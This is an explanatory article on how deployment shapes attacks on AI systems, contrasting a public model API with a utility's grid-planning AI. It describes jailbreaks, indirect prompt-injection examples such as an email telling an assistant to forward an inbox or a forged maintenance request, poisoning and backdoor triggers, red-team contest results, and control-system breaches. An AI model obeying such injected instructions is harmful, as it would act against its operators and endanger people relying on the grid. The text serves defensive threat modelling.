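# Public model APIs and single-operator AI planners: how deployment changes what attackers can do and which defences to buy

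## Two ways of deploying an aligned model, and what can go wrong in each

A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to answer or continue the text it is given. Its developer then trains it further to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. If that training works, the model is aligned, meaning that on ordinary inputs it tries to carry out the intent of its legitimate instructions, within accepted limits. Robustness is the degree to which a system keeps behaving as intended when someone is trying to make it fail. A model can have a lot of one property and very little of the other.

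Machine learning researchers found this gap long before chatbots. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini traced it to *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, a paper then about ten years old, which showed that anyone could easily make a neural network commit arbitrary mistakes. Carlini saw the same pattern in language models. They look aligned on the inputs people naturally give them, but people need them to behave well even in the worst case. The gap arises because training corrects a model's behaviour on a sample of inputs, and an attacker looks for inputs unlike that sample.

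### What an attacker can corrupt

Someone who wants an aligned model to do harm can target four things: which requests the model will carry out, what it treats as true, whom it treats as its principal, and its weights. A principal is a person or organisation whose instructions the model should follow. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model.

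The best-known attacks target what a model will agree to do. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. One well-known kind told ChatGPT to play a character called DAN, for "Do Anything Now". OpenAI patched many such tricks, but new variants kept appearing, according to AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* Jailbreaking some models has since become expensive. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from each of four leading models. The cost differed more than a hundredfold between models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but it did jailbreak Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The UK government's AI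 Security Institute (AISI) employs red teams, who attack systems to find their weaknesses. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models, released six months apart, that differed 40-fold in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them, but the red teams found vulnerabilities in every system they tested.

A model that refuses every bad request can still act on a falsehood. The technology journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his own little-visited website that ranked him first among tech reporters at competitive hot-dog eating and cited a South Dakota contest he had made up. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google were repeating the claim, although he had not hacked anything or persuaded a model to break a rule. Germain recounted this in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

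Confusion about the principal arises because a language model receives instructions and reading matter together and cannot reliably tell them apart. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) separates direct attacks, in which the hostile instructions arrive in a user's own message, from indirect ones, in which they sit in a web page, email or database record that the model reads later. From here on, "prompt injection" means the indirect kind, where the model follows the hidden instructions as if they came from a principal. A typical case is an email containing a line that tells an AI assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the model can operate other software, the injected line can change which tool it uses and what values it enters.

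Attackers can also steal or alter a model's weights, which RAND, the US policy research institute, describes as the parameters that encode its core capabilities. A thief who copies the weights has the model. A subtler attack is to alter them through poisoning, which means planting material in training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. This is often a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (2026) illustrates this with a smart-grid company that fine-tunes a language model (trains it further) on its own historical data to help balance load. The model performs well in normal use, but when the trigger appears, it skews the distribution of load and risks an outage. Nobody knows exactly how hard such an attack would be on a large commercial model, though work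 by AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute in October 2025 suggests that poisoning may be easier than researchers had believed.

Of these attacks, alignment training directly counters only the jailbreak. Better alignment does not protect against false data, and may even make the attack more reliable. If the reading for a power line is false, a system that tries hard to keep that line within its limits will take the wrong action promptly and every time. A backdoor is even worse for anyone relying on tests of ordinary behaviour, because it leaves that behaviour unchanged.

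### Two deployments and the ground between them

Two systems of similar capability can attract quite different attacks, depending on how their owners build and deploy them. RAND's *How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk*, part of the *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* by Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues (2026), starts from this point and lists where high-risk systems tend to fail: the data they read, the tools they operate, the code that joins the parts together, access and identity, hosting, and the handling of outputs. A system's attack surface is the set of all such points where an attacker can influence the system or take something from it. A threat model describes who might attack, what they want, what they can reach and how often they can try.

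This section uses two examples from opposite ends of the range of deployments. The first is a general-purpose model that its developer runs and sells through a public API, an interface that lets anyone who signs up send requests to the model. Customers use it to draft letters, write code or answer visitors' questions on their own websites, so many of the people whose text reaches the model have never signed up themselves.

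The second is a single-principal planner, an AI system that one organisation builds or adapts to choose or recommend actions with serious consequences. Here the organisation is an electricity utility, whose planner reads demand forecasts, weather, maintenance requests and grid measurements. It then proposes a schedule of which power stations should run, at what output, and which lines to connect or disconnect. Control-room engineers approve the schedule before it takes effect. The utility also keeps interlocks, which are simple, separate devices or rules that block dangerous actions regardless of the main controller's commands.

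| | Public API | Utility planner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of users | Millions | A few dozen |
| Trust in users | Low; most are strangers to the developer | High; they are vetted employees |
| Stakes per decision | Usually small, occasionally grave | Often large: equipment, supply to a city |
| Who sees the outputs | Whoever sent the request, including an attacker | Control-room staff, and the equipment that carries out the plan |
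| Who can update the model | The developer, for all customers at once | The utility, usually together with its supplier |
| Speed of an update | Hours to weeks | Weeks to months, after validation |

The planner is a composite of parts that already exist, but it is somewhat ahead of common practice. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that utilities use AI mainly to forecast demand and prioritise maintenance. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) surveys research systems for control rooms, including GridMind, which connects language models to conventional power-flow solvers, and GAIA, which was trained specifically for dispatch. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*,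 reports that the US Department of Energy is funding tools that support grid operators in real time.

The closest system to a single-operator planner in daily use is probably the one at CAISO, California's grid operator. CAISO handles more than 700 requests a day to take power plants or lines out of service, and a set of AI agents now checks over 500 of the next day's requests in under eight minutes each night. These figures come from *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* by Khuhro, an executive at the company that built the system, so they deserve some caution. Staff see the evidence for each recommendation and make the final decision. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, the requests come from transmission owners, generation companies and utilities, so the system reads text written by other organisations even though it has only one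 principal.

*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial for power engineers, gives the clearest account of the harm a wrong decision can do. Grid planners check whether the network would survive the sudden loss of a line or generator, and a violation they miss can damage equipment or black out customers. The tutorial adds that a fluently written schedule can break the grid's limits with no sign of it in the text. In CISA and ASD's ACSC's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (2025), nine government security agencies from seven countries conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for industrial equipment. The agencies note that most language models in companies that run such equipment are on the business network, well away from the controllers. An AI planner with engineers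 approving its schedules and interlocks constraining them is therefore near the limit of what official advice would allow.

The two deployments differ just as sharply in how they are updated. When Gizmodo repeated Germain's question after he published his hoax, both Google and ChatGPT had stopped crediting him (*You Can Hack ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything*). A public provider can make such a correction for everyone, and because so many people use the model, it has a fair chance of hearing that one is needed. Control rooms update their models slowly on purpose. The panel of grid practitioners summarised by Khuhro held that reproducibility and validation matter too much there to retrain a model continuously on the live state of the grid. As a result, a newly discovered weakness also stays in place for longer.

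Most real systems fall somewhere between the two examples. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, Chehade and Zhu (2026) used a public product to build something very similar to one part of the planner. When a utility shuts off power lines in dry, windy weather to prevent wildfires, operators may be able to relieve the rest of the network by shutting off a few more. They may not have time to calculate the best choice, so Chehade and Zhu fine-tuned a commercial OpenAI model on solved examples through the company's API and had it propose up to three additional lines to shut off. A checker then tests whether each proposal uses the permitted format, names only available lines and stays within the limit. If no proposal passes, the system falls back on a safe default, such as doing nothing. On a standard 118-node test network, fine-tuning reduced the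 share of proposals for which a full power-flow calculation failed from half to less than 10%, though a small conventional neural network did even better on that measure. Such a tool would have the same users and stakes as the planner, but its weights would stay with a company that serves the public.

Other mixtures of the two deployments are already on sale. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that Dairyland Power Cooperative developed a private model called VoltWrite for its own use and now offers it as a service to other rural electric cooperatives. The model therefore has several principals, and a compromise of its one supplier would affect them all. Sources also differ on whether a model for grid control rooms can run in the cloud. *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a set of slides from NLR, a US energy laboratory, states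 that security rules for the grid allowed no cloud service in the control room, and proposes a model small enough to run on a laptop on the premises. But at the 2026 panel, another national laboratory pointed to demonstrated ways of building cloud-based control-room software that complies with those rules.

Strangers may still be able to reach a model that has a single owner. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that a cursory search had turned up hundreds of personal AI agents whose servers were exposed to the internet. Each agent had one trusted user and no public customers, but an intruder could take its credentials, insert messages into its conversations and alter its replies before the owner saw them. These agents belonged to hobbyists and professionals, and a utility would presumably secure its own better.

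### The question in dispute

A public API clearly needs to be robust to attack, but it is harder to say whether a single-operator planner does. In early 2023, a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum where alignment researchers debate, observed that ChatGPT has to withstand attack because some of its roughly 100 million users are deliberately trying to break it. The contributor could not see where the same pressure would come from for a powerful system without public users. Imagining that such a system would look for holes in its own safety measures seemed to assume that its designers had already failed.

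Attacks or failures in a single-operator planner could come from three sources. Outside attackers may still reach the system through stolen credentials or the data it reads. A supply-chain attacker may tamper with the training data, software or weights before the owner switches the system on. The system's own search may also cause failures without any attacker, since a planner that scores thousands of possible schedules will tend to select those that its scoring rule wrongly favours.

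These answers call for different spending. Access controls do little about a poisoned model, and neither they nor a trustworthy supplier would repair a faulty scoring rule. The dispute is partly over how much any of this matters for an aligned system. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), also from FAR.AI, argues that an aligned main system would not necessarily be dangerous just because attackers could exploit it. It sees a larger risk in the helper models that developers use to train or check the main system, because flaws in a helper can damage the main system's alignment. For a planner that schedules live equipment, how reassuring the first claim is depends heavily on who can reach the planner and how many attempts they get. Attackers seldom stop at one attempt. A campaign is a series of attempts by one attacker that ends in success, detection or abandonment,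 and strangers can start one against a public API for the price of the requests.

Older kinds of computing have long records of both situations. Operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor or control physical equipment, resembles the planner. It includes programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small industrial computers that switch pumps, valves and breakers, and supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA), the software operators use to monitor and control equipment over a wide area. These systems serve a few trusted staff, control things that can break or explode, and change slowly. Their owners often relied on an air gap, the absence of any network connection to the outside. Windows and the iPhone resemble the API, because their vast numbers of users include attackers and the vendor can send a fix to everyone.

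## Working out who can reach the system, how often and with what feedback

The two histories are of little use to owners until they know which one their own system resembles. A threat model can answer that question better than a label such as "internal". Building one takes four steps: listing every channel through which somebody could influence the system, naming the attackers who could use those channels, estimating how many attempts each would get, and weighing the harm a successful attack would do. Feedback matters throughout, because an attacker who sees the result of one attempt can improve the next.

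### Listing the channels

RAND's list of six weak points is the place to start. Staff, suppliers and updates each need a different defence, so it helps to give them separate rows, which makes nine channels. Each entry below names who could use that channel to influence one of the two running examples.

| Channel | Public API | Utility planner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User requests | Anyone who signs up, and visitors to customers' websites | Vetted employees, or a thief with an employee's login |
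| Retrieved documents and sensor data | Anyone who can publish a web page or email a customer | Weather services, contractors who file maintenance requests, anyone who can reach a meter or its connection |
| Tools and outputs | Customers, who choose which tools the model may operate | Staff who run the power-flow software and the scheduling database |
| Connecting code | Each customer's own programmers | The utility's programmers and the firm that installed the planner |
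| Accounts | Strangers with an email address and a payment card, thieves with a customer's access key | A few dozen people, and the programs that log in on their behalf |
| Hosting | The developer's cloud provider and its administrators | Administrators of the utility's servers, or of a rented cloud |
| Training data and updates | Authors of web pages, data contractors, users whose chats the developer trains on | Whoever keeps the historical grid records, and whoever prepares the supplier's updates |
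| Staff | The developer's engineers and support workers | Control-room engineers, IT administrators, visiting technicians |
| Supplier | Makers of chips and of open-source software | The model's developer, the installer, and their own suppliers |

RAND traces most real-world failures to the connecting code rather than the model. Typical faults are a memory that stores harmful content and a pipeline that lets the model chain steps unsafely. Smith and Ingram (2025) of Sandia, a US national laboratory, reach a similar view in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*. They treat the model as one component among sensors, data stores and ordinary software, and argue that an intruder already on the network will often find it more practical to tamper with the AI system directly than to craft mathematically optimised inputs for the model.

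One of their cases shows that an attack can start in the software used to build a system. In late 2022, somebody uploaded a malicious package to the main public index of Python software under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning toolkit. The standard installer preferred the public copy, which collected user names, system settings and files and sent them out. If a utility's programmers had installed that version, malicious code would have been on its machines before anyone logged in to the planner.

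A planner with no public users can still receive untrusted input, and overlooking this is the most common mistake at this stage. Suppose an attacker who controls a contractor's mailbox sends a routine request to take a transformer out of service, with an added sentence telling any automated system that the neighbouring line is also unavailable. The planner's users are all vetted employees who have done nothing wrong, but an attacker has written part of its input. California's grid operator already uses AI agents to read requests from other companies, so this channel exists in practice.

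In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, its public report on how it tested the model, Anthropic adds that the sender of such a message does not have to pick a victim. If the attack works, one email sent to a thousand inboxes compromises every assistant that summarises it. Dziemian (2026) reports that in a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack AI agents through material the agents read, and none of the 13 models withstood them all. Such attacks are part of the answer to the LessWrong contributor's question about where the pressure on a system without public users would come from.

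False measurements are harder to spot than injected text, because a wrong number contains no instruction for a filter to find. A meter that reports 80 megawatts when the true figure is 120 looks like any other meter. A practical and effective remedy, when listing what the model reads, is to trace who could have written or altered each item until the trail reaches someone the owner has either vetted or never heard of.

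### Naming the attackers by means and motive

"Hackers" is too vague a category to plan defences against. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, sort attackers into five tiers, from low-skilled people who try often to operators with the resources of a state. The tiers describe people who use an AI model to attack somebody else, but they can also be used for people who attack the AI system itself.

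Most attackers of a public API want a customer's data or help with something the model refuses to do, and there are many of them. The planner has fewer likely attackers, but their motives are stronger. An extortion gang would like to be able to threaten a blackout, and a hostile state may want to hold that ability in reserve for a crisis. An aggrieved engineer already has a login. Less obviously, a generating company would earn more if the planner scheduled its plants more often, and it could skew the information it already sends the utility every day without breaking into anything.

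An attacker's motive affects what counts as an attack. Smith and Ingram observe that intruders used to seek wider access to a network, and that AI gives them a reason to manipulate outputs instead, by slowing a system down, flooding it with false alarms or making it less accurate. Someone who makes the planner's schedules slightly worse for a month costs the utility money and may teach its engineers to ignore the planner, without tripping an interlock.

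*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) separates insiders from outsiders and then grades attackers by what they know. A black-box attacker can only send queries and read the answers, a white-box attacker knows the model's design and can access the model or its training data, and a grey-box attacker has part of that knowledge. An attacker with ordinary user access to a public API is a black-box attacker with excellent feedback, because each reply arrives within seconds. An outsider who feeds false data to the planner usually sees no reply and may have to watch for days to learn which power stations ran.

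That lack of feedback protects the planner, but less than it seems to. If the utility adapted a model that anyone can rent or download, an outsider can practise attacks on the original, where the utility's monitoring will never record them. Tests with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, show that such practice carries over to other models. Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then ran it unchanged against newer ones, with 200 attempts per scenario. Against Fable 5.1, with Anthropic's detectors for injected text switched on, Shade succeeded in 2.05% of attempts and at least once in 18 of the 40 scenarios. As Anthropic points out, Shade had been trained on the same scenarios. Real attackers seldom know their target so well, though a former contractor of the utility might.

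### Counting the attempts

Let p be the probability that a single attempt succeeds, and suppose for now that attempts are independent, so that one failure does not change the odds of the next attempt. All of n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A test report might present a per-attempt success rate of p = 0.02 as 98% robustness. An attacker who makes 50 attempts without being noticed has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

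Now let the defender notice each failed attempt with probability d, and let that end the campaign. An attempt can succeed, with probability p. It can fail and give the attacker away, with probability (1 − p)d. Or it can fail unnoticed, which leaves the attacker exactly where they started. Only success and detection stop the campaign, so the probability that it ends in success is

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

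With p still at 0.02 and d = 0.2, this comes to 9%, even with no limit on the number of attempts. The detector in this example is poor, missing four out of five failures, but it works because the attacker has to escape it every time and the campaign ends in fewer than five attempts on average.

The result depends on what "ends the campaign" means. If the attacker can start again under a new name, each account brings another 9% chance, and the probability of at least one success is 18% with two accounts and 86% with 20. The value of detection therefore depends on how hard it is for the attacker to return. When p is small compared with d, the formula is close to p/d, so doubling the detection rate helps about as much as halving the success rate of a single attempt (either change lowers the 9% to about 5%). A public API provider's bans achieve little while new accounts cost almost nothing. An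 attacker who loses a stolen login at a utility with a few dozen users has few others to steal, and the discovery may alert the whole control room.

The planner's owner should not rely on that advantage too early. If nobody records what the planner reads, d is zero and the formula gives 1, so a patient attacker eventually gets in. An engineer who spots an absurd meter reading and discards it has stopped one attempt, but the campaign continues until somebody finds out how the reading got there and closes the route. The value of d depends on the owner's logs and staff, so no outside benchmark can supply it.

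Benchmarks suggest values of p for a public model, but a planner's owner has to estimate it from the steps an attack would need. Anterola and colleagues do this for attacks on company networks by multiplying the probability of each stage, given that the earlier ones have succeeded. An outsider who wants a false line rating in an approved schedule might have to take over a contractor's account, file a request that looks normal, get the planner to accept it, and then get it past the engineer. If each of these four steps works half the time, an attempt succeeds about 6% of the time. If there is a second, separate route with the same chance of success, an attacker who tries both succeeds about 12% of the time. This is one reason to list the channels before calculating any probabilities.

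Such estimates are rough. For one type of network attack, Anterola and colleagues calculated a success probability of 0.084 by multiplying the probabilities for each stage, but measured 0.60 in a test where a model completed six attacks out of ten. They report the sevenfold gap as an open problem. A planner's owner should expect errors of that size and check whether they would change the decision.

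### Where independence fails

Real attempts are not independent, and the simple formula can err in either direction.

The formula that treats attempts as independent overstates the danger when some targets are easier to break than others. In Anthropic's earlier system card for Claude Opus 5, a single injection attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. The formula predicts a 38% chance of success within 15 attempts, but the measured figure was 20.0%. The gap is larger in the Shade results. With a 2.05% success rate and 200 independent attempts per scenario, Shade should have broken 39 of the 40 scenarios, but it broke 18. The average combines scenarios that break easily with others that hardly ever do, so once the weak ones have been broken, further attempts are mostly against the strong ones. The owner of a weak system still faces a high risk from repeated attempts.

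Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this unevenness by giving each harmful request its own success probability, drawn from a Beta distribution, which can be bell- or U-shaped. When n is large, the share of requests that fail on all n attempts shrinks in proportion to n^(−α). A smaller α means that more requests are nearly unbreakable, so this share shrinks more slowly.

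Suppose 100 attempts per request break 40% of the requests in a test. If every request were equally breakable, 1,000 attempts would break more than 99% of them. With α = 0.4, a value Feng and colleagues use in a simulation, the figure is 76%. In their experiments, this method used only 100 attempts to predict the success rate at 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. The ranking of attacks can also change as attempts increase. Of two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, the one that did worse on a single attempt was ahead by the fifteenth, so a buyer who relies on single-attempt scores can choose the wrong defence.

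Researchers disagree about how far such curves can be extrapolated. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses findings that the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power of the number of attempts, for both mathematical problems and jailbreaks. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), however, finds no clean power law for jailbreaks and attributes an apparent speed-up at very large numbers of attempts to the limited size of the test sets. On this evidence, it looks reasonable to extrapolate to ten times as many attempts, but not to a thousand times as many.

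The simple formula understates the danger when attackers learn, because Feng and colleagues assume that a given request has the same odds of success on every attempt. In tests by AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, almost every confirmed jailbreak came from an attacking model that used each refusal to rewrite its prompt. It usually got through within one or two rewrites. Fixed tricks such as ciphers and role-play templates worked at most 0.2% of the time over roughly 50,000 attempts. A cap on attempts per user would barely have hindered the attacking model, because it needed so few. Less informative refusals might have hindered it, but the results do not test that.

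Repeated failures by unskilled attackers are weak evidence that a system is secure. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that training has made prompt injection much harder, but he still would not let a system act where one successful injection could do irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts do not guarantee that someone with a better method will fail.

A measured p also goes out of date. In the earlier card, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, on a set of 1,130 attacks that Gray Swan had collected. For the Fable 5.1 card, Gray Swan had enlarged the set to 1,804 attacks, and the figure for Opus 5 rose to 4.8% even though the later test ran with Anthropic's blocking filters on. The added attacks and scenarios most likely explain the rise. Anyone who copies p from a published test should note its date and what the attackers could do.

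### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

A public provider can suffer serious failures even without an attack campaign. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the expected number of failures as the number of requests multiplied by the failure rate. At a billion requests a day, a failure rate of one in a million means a thousand failures a day. At the same rate, a planner that drew up 300 schedules a day would fail about once every nine years.

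A test of ordinary size won't reveal a failure rate that low. Two thousand trials typically produce no failures, and *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) warns against treating that result as a failure rate of zero. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a partial solution in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led from Anthropic. A query that the model refuses nearly every time may still draw a harmful answer once in ten thousand tries, and they can estimate that small probability even when no harmful answer has appeared. For some behaviours, they can compute it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

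Jones and colleagues estimate this probability for every query in a test set, keep the ten highest, and convert each probability q to a score, −log(−log q). The highest scores tend to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so extending the line gives an estimate of the highest q likely in a much larger deployment. The chance of at least one failure across the deployment is 1 minus the product of (1 − q) over all queries, which is the earlier formula with a different probability for each attempt. This chance can be high even when q is low for every query.

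When forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a wider set of tests, forecasts for the worst single query were too low 34% of the time, an error that can falsely reassure developers. The longest forecasts covered a thousandfold increase in query volume, still far less than the gap between a typical test set and a popular API. The method also assumes that users in deployment send the same mix of queries as in the test, and that attackers do not adapt.

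Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested what happens when that first assumption fails. They forecast how likely each of eleven models was to begin a reply with an offensive word on real user prompts labelled "toxic", and the forecast was too low for all eleven. They trace part of the problem to rare kinds of input. If one prompt in a hundred million gets a model to comply with something it should refuse, a test set of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion real prompts will contain about a hundred. A line fitted to the common prompts cannot predict how the model will respond to a kind of prompt missing from the test set. Their remedy is to train the model so that its worst failures follow the line more closely. This cut the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments, a password-guarding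 game and a simulated grid of traps. Neither is close to a commercial deployment.

Attackers look for inputs that a test set lacks. A forecast of this sort is therefore best treated as a lower bound on failures in a public API, covering those that ordinary traffic will turn up by accident. It is less useful for the planner, which makes too few decisions for one-in-a-billion accidents to matter much. The planner's dangerous inputs, such as an ice storm combined with a false line rating, may also have no precedent in the utility's records.

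### Adding the consequences

A campaign that is likely to succeed may not be worth much money to prevent. Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected annual harm from each type of attack as N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. They then multiply the result by a factor for how the developer releases the model, which is 1 for an ordinary public API.

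| Form of access | Multiplier, least skilled attackers | Multiplier, state-level attackers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open weights, which anyone can download | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Public API | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Public API with safety filters | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| Developer's own staff only | About 0 | About 0 |

These values are illustrative guesses by Anterola and colleagues, who describe them as uncited priors. Nobody has measured them, and some look doubtful. For example, the multipliers for safety filters imply that filters hold back states better than amateurs, but one would expect the opposite if skilled attackers are better at getting round filters.

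The reasoning behind the row for vetted customers is more persuasive than its numbers. Each multiplier combines the attacker's chance of getting access, how much of the model's ability remains available, how fast the attacker can work and how often they escape notice, and then allows for leaks. Anterola and colleagues put the chance of access at 0.01 for low-skilled attackers, who rarely pass an identity check, and close to 1 for states, which can set up a front company, recruit an insider or pose as a legitimate customer. Vetting therefore cuts the harm from low-skilled attackers a thousandfold but the harm from states only about elevenfold. Nearly all of the reduction for states has to come from limits on use and from monitoring after their agents have become customers.

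Restricting access to a public model can be very worthwhile. Anterola and colleagues estimate that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in cybercrime damage through a public API but $0.32 billion through vetted access, largely because the two lowest tiers of attackers account for 73% of the public API figure. They are confident in the broad conclusion about public access but not in the exact sums, which depend on a baseline for global cybercrime that could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimates also leave out any benefit to defenders from the same model.

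A utility should be careful not to take a low multiplier in the bottom row of the table as a sign of safety. The multipliers measure how much harm people could do to others by using the model, not how easily outsiders could turn it against its owner. If only employees can use a planner, it may score close to zero because outsiders can do very little with it directly, but it could still act on a forged maintenance request.

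The product N × P × h also gives the expected loss for the planner, even though the multipliers do not carry over. Suppose, with invented figures, that a public API faces 100,000 campaigns a year (N), that 9% succeed (P), and that each success costs $500 (h). The expected loss is $4.5 million a year. A utility that faces one serious campaign a year, with the same 9% chance of success and $50 million of damage if it succeeds, has the same expected loss. The API provider can lower N by making accounts harder to replace, and would see the result in its figures within weeks. The utility has little influence over whether a state targets it, so it has to reduce P and h. It would learn very little from its own losses, which would come about eleven years apart at these rates.

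## Checking whether an isolated system is really isolated: the record of industrial control systems

The figure of one serious campaign a year for the utility in that example depends on few outsiders being able to reach its planner. For decades, owners of power stations, refineries and waterworks assumed the same about their control systems. Much of the isolation they relied on did not exist, yet attackers destroyed surprisingly little.

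### Equipment that obeys whoever reaches it

A programmable logic controller (PLC) reads its sensors, runs its program and sets its outputs many times a second. It also exchanges short messages with operators' screens. In Modbus, a message format that the manufacturer Modicon published in 1979 and that industry still uses widely, each message gives the number of the device, a code for the operation and the address of a register, a numbered slot in the device's memory. A write message also carries the new value. Modbus messages have no field for a password or a signature, so a device that receives a well-formed order to set a pump's register to "on" will start the pump, whoever sent the order.

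This was a reasonable design in 1979, because the message travelled along a cable inside a fence, and anyone who could touch the cable could also have turned the valve by hand. Plants then kept their controllers for twenty or thirty years, so equipment designed for that cable stayed in service long after its surroundings had changed. Operators also put uptime ahead of patching, because an update can mean stopping a process that runs day and night. When manufacturers moved the same messages onto ordinary computer networks, they left the contents mostly unchanged. Anyone with a network route to the controller could now do what had once required a visit to the site.

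Protection therefore depended almost entirely on the air gap being real. If a firewall fails, an office computer will usually still require a password, but many PLCs will not.

### Looking for the gap

In May 2011, Sean McGurk, who ran the US Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity operations centre, told a House subcommittee that in hundreds of vulnerability assessments at private companies, his teams had never found a control network fully separate from the company's business network. They found 11 direct connections between the two on average, and 250 in the most extreme cases. The companies were not a random sample, and a well-configured firewall can limit what an attacker can do through a connection. Even so, the choice of companies is unlikely to explain why hundreds of assessments found no fully separate network.

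Eric Byres, a control-system security engineer, explained the finding in *The Air Gap: SCADA's Enduring Security Myth* (2013). A modern plant needs a steady supply of outside information, such as software updates, new control logic and help from the vendor. If the owner cuts the network connection, staff bring the same files in on laptops and USB sticks, which are harder to monitor and can carry malware just as easily. Byres concluded that owners should accept the connections and manage them. He worked for a company that sold industrial firewalls, so he had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the cases below mostly support it.

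His argument overlooks that a gap deprives attackers of feedback even when files cross it. An intruder with a live connection can look around, try a command and see what happens. Malware on a USB stick has to carry all its instructions, and its makers may wait months to learn whether it worked. The previous section showed that this feedback is very useful to attackers.

Many controllers today have no air gap at all, and anyone can find them with an internet scanning service. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2023 that nearly 100,000 industrial control systems were exposed to the internet (linked in its 2026 article *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs*). Censys, which runs one such scanner, counted about 145,000 exposed services in 2024. For the same year, Palo Alto Networks' *OT Leaders Share Unique Insights on the Industrial Risk Landscape* reports 19.6 million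 OT-related systems, after a 332% rise in exposed devices and services.

The largest of these counts is nearly 200 times the smallest, so they must be measuring different things. Palo Alto Networks, which sells network security, counts broadly and finds about 11 systems at each internet address. The smaller counts are probably a better guide to the number of exposed controllers, though they too include heating systems in single buildings and decoys that researchers have set up. An owner needs to know whether the organisation's own addresses are on the list, which a total cannot show.

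Owners can sincerely believe that a control system is isolated when it isn't. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) warns that companies whose suppliers or installers have remote access may not realise that their controllers are exposed. The US agencies recommend inventorying the controllers, auditing the firewall rules for the port they use, and checking for unauthorised routes between the corporate and industrial networks. A network diagram can't replace these checks, because it shows only the connections that people have recorded.

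The utility would have to add its planner to the list. Data enters the planner from outside and its schedules go to the control room, so it is the kind of connection McGurk's teams were counting. A utility with a real air gap would lose it by installing the planner, unless staff carried every input across by hand.

### How attackers got in

| Case | Route in | What the attack took | Physical result |
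| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stuxnet, Iran, discovered 2010 | USB sticks and infected engineering files | Four unknown Windows flaws, two stolen signing certificates, close knowledge of the plant | About 1,000 centrifuges put out of action |
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Email attachments, then stolen remote logins | Months of preparation, but no flaw in the control equipment | About 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours |
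| Ukraine, December 2016 | The grid company's office network | Malware that could send grid commands itself | Part of Kyiv without power for about an hour |
| Triton, Saudi Arabia, 2017 | Office network, then an engineer's workstation | Reverse engineering of a safety controller | Two plant shutdowns, no injuries |
| Unitronics controllers, several countries, 2023 | Directly over the internet | A default password | Defaced screens, some waterworks on manual control |
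| Polish energy sites, December 2025 | Remote-access devices on the internet | Logins without a second check, default passwords | Loss of remote control at about 30 wind and solar sites, which kept generating |
| US water and energy controllers, 2026 | Directly over the internet | The manufacturers' own software | False readings on screens, changes in water pressure in some towns |

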